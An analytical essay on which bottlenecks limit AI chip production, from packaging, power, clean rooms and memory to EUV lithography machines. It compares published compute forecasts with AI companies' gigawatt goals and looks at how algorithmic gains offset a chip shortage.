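According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, packaging was the first major bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025, and it eased as TSMC expanded. In this step, called CoWoS, TSMC finishes an AI chip by mounting the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* reports that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its 3- to 5-nanometre wafers. The supply of EUV machines therefore did not limit AI chip production that year.

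TSMC expanded packaging much faster than ASML can expand machine output. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts CoWoS packaging capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later, nearly a fivefold increase.

Enverus still called packaging the main near-term bottleneck in June 2026, according to Haubert. Enverus and Epoch AI could both be right. TSMC's packaging capacity was expected to reach 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which would make the year's average about 58% higher than in 2025. If orders for AI chips grew faster than that, packaging would become scarce again.

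The next bottleneck, in 2025, was power. Patel agreed with his interviewer about this, but considered power easier to fix than chip supply. A data centre takes less than a year to build (Amazon has built one in eight months), whereas a chip factory takes two to three years. Companies can also pay for their own power plants. Kearl reports that Meta is funding ten gas plants for a single data centre in Louisiana, in a deal for over 7 gigawatts.

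### Clean rooms and memory

By 2026 the shortage had moved to chip factories. The investment site Longport quotes Patel as saying that clean rooms were the biggest bottleneck in chip manufacturing in 2026 and 2027. Patel says that when Google asked TSMC for more chips, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026.

The pressure is greatest on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are moving their AI chips to it in 2026. SemiAnalysis expects AI to take just under 60% of the process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, including the central processors and network chips that AI servers need. After that, displacing other products could increase AI production on this process by at most another sixth.

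AI's share of all EUV passes is much lower, but the remaining machines could help make more AI chips only if chipmakers converted the production lines that use them or AI companies designed chips for those lines. AI chips can therefore be in short supply even when AI uses less than half of the world's EUV capacity.

Memory may remain scarce for longer. SK Hynix and Micron have said the shortage will last until 2028 or even 2030, according to van Gerven. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and The Decoder reports that the next generation will take even more. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares*. That increase could reflect higher prices as well as larger quantities.

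AI companies can't easily switch to ordinary DRAM. A chip has limited space along its edges for connections to memory. One stack of the latest high-bandwidth memory moves about 2.5 terabytes a second. Patel estimates that ordinary DRAM would move 64 to 128 gigabytes a second in the same space, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Slower chips might suit some long-running tasks, but Patel thinks the customers who pay most also want quick results.

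Memory is only partly a separate constraint from EUV machines, because making DRAM also requires them. In Patel's calculation, DRAM accounts for about 42% of the EUV passes needed for a gigawatt of AI chips. But each DRAM wafer needs far fewer passes than a logic wafer, so memory makers are likely to run out of clean-room space before EUV machines. Once their new factories open in late 2027 or 2028, they will compete with logic makers for machines.

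### When machines become the tightest limit

ASML expects to fall short of demand from 2027, which is consistent with Patel's forecast that EUV machines will become the binding constraint in 2028 or 2029. It takes eight months from shipping a machine to finishing chips, so a machine that ASML couldn't deliver in July 2027 would have started contributing around March 2028. The shortfall should therefore affect chip production mainly in 2028 and 2029.

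The first effects would probably be small. TD Cowen's estimates imply that customers will want about 16 more EUV machines in 2027 than ASML can deliver. If their deliveries had been spread over 2027, those machines would have done the work of about 12 full-time machines in 2028, when about 412 low-NA machines should be contributing to finished chips. The loss would be about 3% of world output. Assuming AI has 30% of capacity, the loss would be about 10% of AI chip production if all the missing machines had gone to AI.

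Even when machines are in short supply, other things may also limit chip production. Chipmakers may order more machines than they can install on time, and only some have clean rooms ready. For TSMC, which didn't expect a shortage of equipment, the limit in 2027 may still be how quickly it can finish factories.

In one Enverus publication, Kearl calls ASML's deliveries the primary constraint on AI compute, whereas the company's press release about his report names packaging. These claims can be reconciled because the release describes packaging and memory as near-term constraints and EUV deliveries as a longer-term one, but it gives no year for the change.

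Most likely, clean rooms, memory and packaging will limit AI chips through 2027, and EUV machines will become the main limit in 2028 or 2029. EUV machines will become the main limit later than that if memory makers' factories open late or AI companies can't finance their data centres. Without that financing, demand would be lower than any of the supply limits.

### How forecasts of AI compute treat EUV

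Most forecasts of AI compute don't count EUV machines. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined chips, power, data and the delays in moving data between processors. It found that packaging and memory would limit growth in AI chip production to between 30% and 100% a year. The model also capped production based on TSMC's total output of advanced wafers, but this cap made little difference by 2030. Epoch AI used TSMC's past investment and production, not a count of machines, to estimate that leading-edge wafer production would grow 5% to 20% a year.

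Epoch AI was right about packaging and memory in the short term, but its figures for wafers and power were too low. Its later estimates put world production of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers at about 2.5 million in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. That 53% increase may be somewhat overstated, because Epoch AI calculates wafer numbers from TSMC's revenue, assuming fixed prices. The installed base of EUV machines grew by only about 17% in 2025, so chipmakers must have used existing machines more heavily, installed faster ones, or both. Any gain from using idle machines can't be repeated once those machines are busy.

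Epoch AI's central estimate, which it called conservative, was that about 30 gigawatts of power would be available for AI data centres in the United States by 2030. Patel puts the capacity added there in 2026 alone at about 20 gigawatts.

Dean's April 2025 model also left out EUV machines. He expected packaging and memory to limit growth in AI chip production to 1.65-fold a year through 2027, and a shortage of wafers to slow it to about 1.25-fold a year after that. He considered it very unlikely that wafers would limit production before the end of 2027, because AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre capacity in 2023 and would need no more than about 40% by 2027 even if their production doubled every year.

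AI's share of those wafers rose about as fast as in Dean's example, to about 12% in 2025. But Dean treated the 3- and 5-nanometre processes as one pool, and the largest chip designers all moved to 3 nanometres at about the same time. That process became scarce in 2026, at least a year before he expected wafers to matter. His growth rate for the years after 2027 looks more plausible, because it is almost the same as the 23% a year by which the number of contributing low-NA machines would grow if output levelled off at 110. AI could still grow faster by taking a larger share of the wafers.

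Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2026 for a scenario about Europe's position in AI, does include a figure for EUV supply. Europe 2031 builds on Dean's forecast and expects growth in the world's AI compute to slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limited EUV supply. AI data centres would reach about 370 gigawatts that year, up from about 30 at the start of 2026. As a check, it applies Patel's figure of 700 machines to 2031 and calculates that the machines could make 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips between 2026 and 2031 if they made nothing else.

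Europe 2031 says its forecast is well within this bound, but the margin depends on AI's share of EUV passes. Its check assumes a 50% share, which seems high as an average over the whole period. AI would need an average share of 39% to 44% to add 340 gigawatts in six years. At the 30% that Enverus expects for 2030, the machines could make chips for only 234 to 261 gigawatts. However, ASML's plans would put more than 700 low-NA machines in place by the end of 2030, a year earlier than Europe 2031 assumes.

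The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, is also updating its compute forecast. Europe 2031 says its own forecast of slower growth is in line with that forthcoming work.

Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, identify skilled labour as the bottleneck over the next decade, which fits Patel's argument about specialists at ASML's suppliers. But their ceiling of 10^36 cumulative operations by 2034 is about 25,000 times the highest yearly total that Epoch AI projected for the world's AI chips in 2030, so it places no practical limit on AI compute this decade. A calculator for a Stanford course sets growth in chip production at 45% a year and growth in compute demand at 310%, but doesn't break chip production down into machines.

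| Forecast | Date | What limits chip production | How EUV enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, scaling to 2030 | August 2024 | Packaging and memory | Not an input |
| Dean | April 2025 | Packaging and memory, then wafers after 2027 | Not an input |
| Negele and colleagues | 2025 | Skilled labour | No number in the abstract |
| Patel | March 2026 | Factories and memory, then EUV | A number: 700 machines by 2030 |
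| Haubert, for Enverus | June 2026 | Packaging and memory, then EUV | An assumption: AI gets about 30% of passes in 2030 |
| Europe 2031 | 2026 | Mainly EUV | A number: about 700 machines by 2031 |
| Epoch AI, chip components | 2026 | Measures wafers, packaging and memory | Not an input |

Leaving out EUV was reasonable in 2024 and 2025, when packaging and memory were much scarcer. It is now a serious omission in a forecast to 2030. A forecaster can still include EUV indirectly through the growth of wafer production, but would have to allow for the end of the spare capacity that chipmakers used in 2025.

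### What the AI companies want

Patel says Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space by 2028 or 2029, which is more than Altman's goal of 52 gigawatts a year for OpenAI. Solar panels in orbit might avoid the wait for electricity on the ground, but the chips would still depend on the same supply of EUV machines.

Patel thinks Anthropic and Google probably each need as much as OpenAI, but these are his guesses, not the companies' plans. The table compares all four figures with the roughly 185 gigawatts that low-NA machines could contribute in 2030 if they made only AI chips. That estimate is based on Patel's throughput figure and ASML output of 110 machines a year from 2028.

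| | Gigawatts a year | Share of 185 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Altman's goal | 52 | 28% |
| Anthropic, Patel's guess | 52 | 28% |
| Google, Patel's guess | 52 | 28% |
| Musk's goal | 100 | 54% |
| Total | 256 | 138% |

One of these companies could reach its goal, but not all four. If AI got half of all EUV passes, about 93 gigawatts would be available, little more than a third of the four goals combined. That total may count some chips twice, since Google also supplies Anthropic, but it leaves out Meta, Amazon's own needs and every company in China.

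Musk's goal is the hardest to meet because it comes earliest. On ASML's current plans, low-NA machines could support about 122 gigawatts of AI compute in 2028 and 153 in 2029 if they made only AI chips. Musk would need 82% of that world capacity in 2028 or about two thirds of it in 2029.

Altman has more time, but OpenAI would have to grow very quickly. Patel expected OpenAI to have about 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 10 gigawatts a year later. To go from adding about 4 gigawatts in 2027 to adding 52 in 2030, OpenAI would have to more than double its yearly additions three years in a row.

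A single company can grow its compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing this, and that their growth will depend more on total chip production once their share is large. Dean expected the leading company's share of world compute to grow 1.5-fold a year through 2027, which raised the forecast for that company's compute growth from 2.25-fold to 3.4-fold a year. The leading AI companies could therefore keep growing quickly for a year or two after the supply of EUV machines began to limit the industry.

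### Why a shortage wouldn't fix the pace of AI progress

EUV machines limit how many new chips can be made, but they don't limit how much AI companies can do with those chips. Existing chips also stay in use, so total computing power keeps growing even if yearly production stops growing.

Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Patel says that GPT-5.4 is both much better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so one of Nvidia's older H100 chips can generate more text with it. This has helped keep old chips valuable. Patel estimates that running an H100 over five years costs $1.40 an hour, but he has seen AI companies agree to pay as much as $2.40 an hour to rent one for another two or three years. Scarcity also raises that price, since companies would pay less for old chips if they could buy all the new ones they wanted.

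As an illustration of how these effects combine, suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every year. If computing power triples each year, AI companies can do six times as much as the year before. If a shortage of machines cuts growth in computing power to 62% a year, they can do 3.2 times as much. Progress is then considerably slower, but still much faster than the 20% growth in EUV capacity.

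This calculation assumes that algorithms would improve at the same rate if chips were scarce, but they may not. Researchers need computing power to test new ideas, and Dean expected the leading AI company to devote about 35% of its computing power to research experiments by the end of 2027. A company could protect those experiments by serving fewer customers, but it would lose revenue that pays for chips. If the shortage cut the yearly gain from algorithms from twofold to 1.5-fold, AI companies could do only 2.4 times as much each year as the year before.
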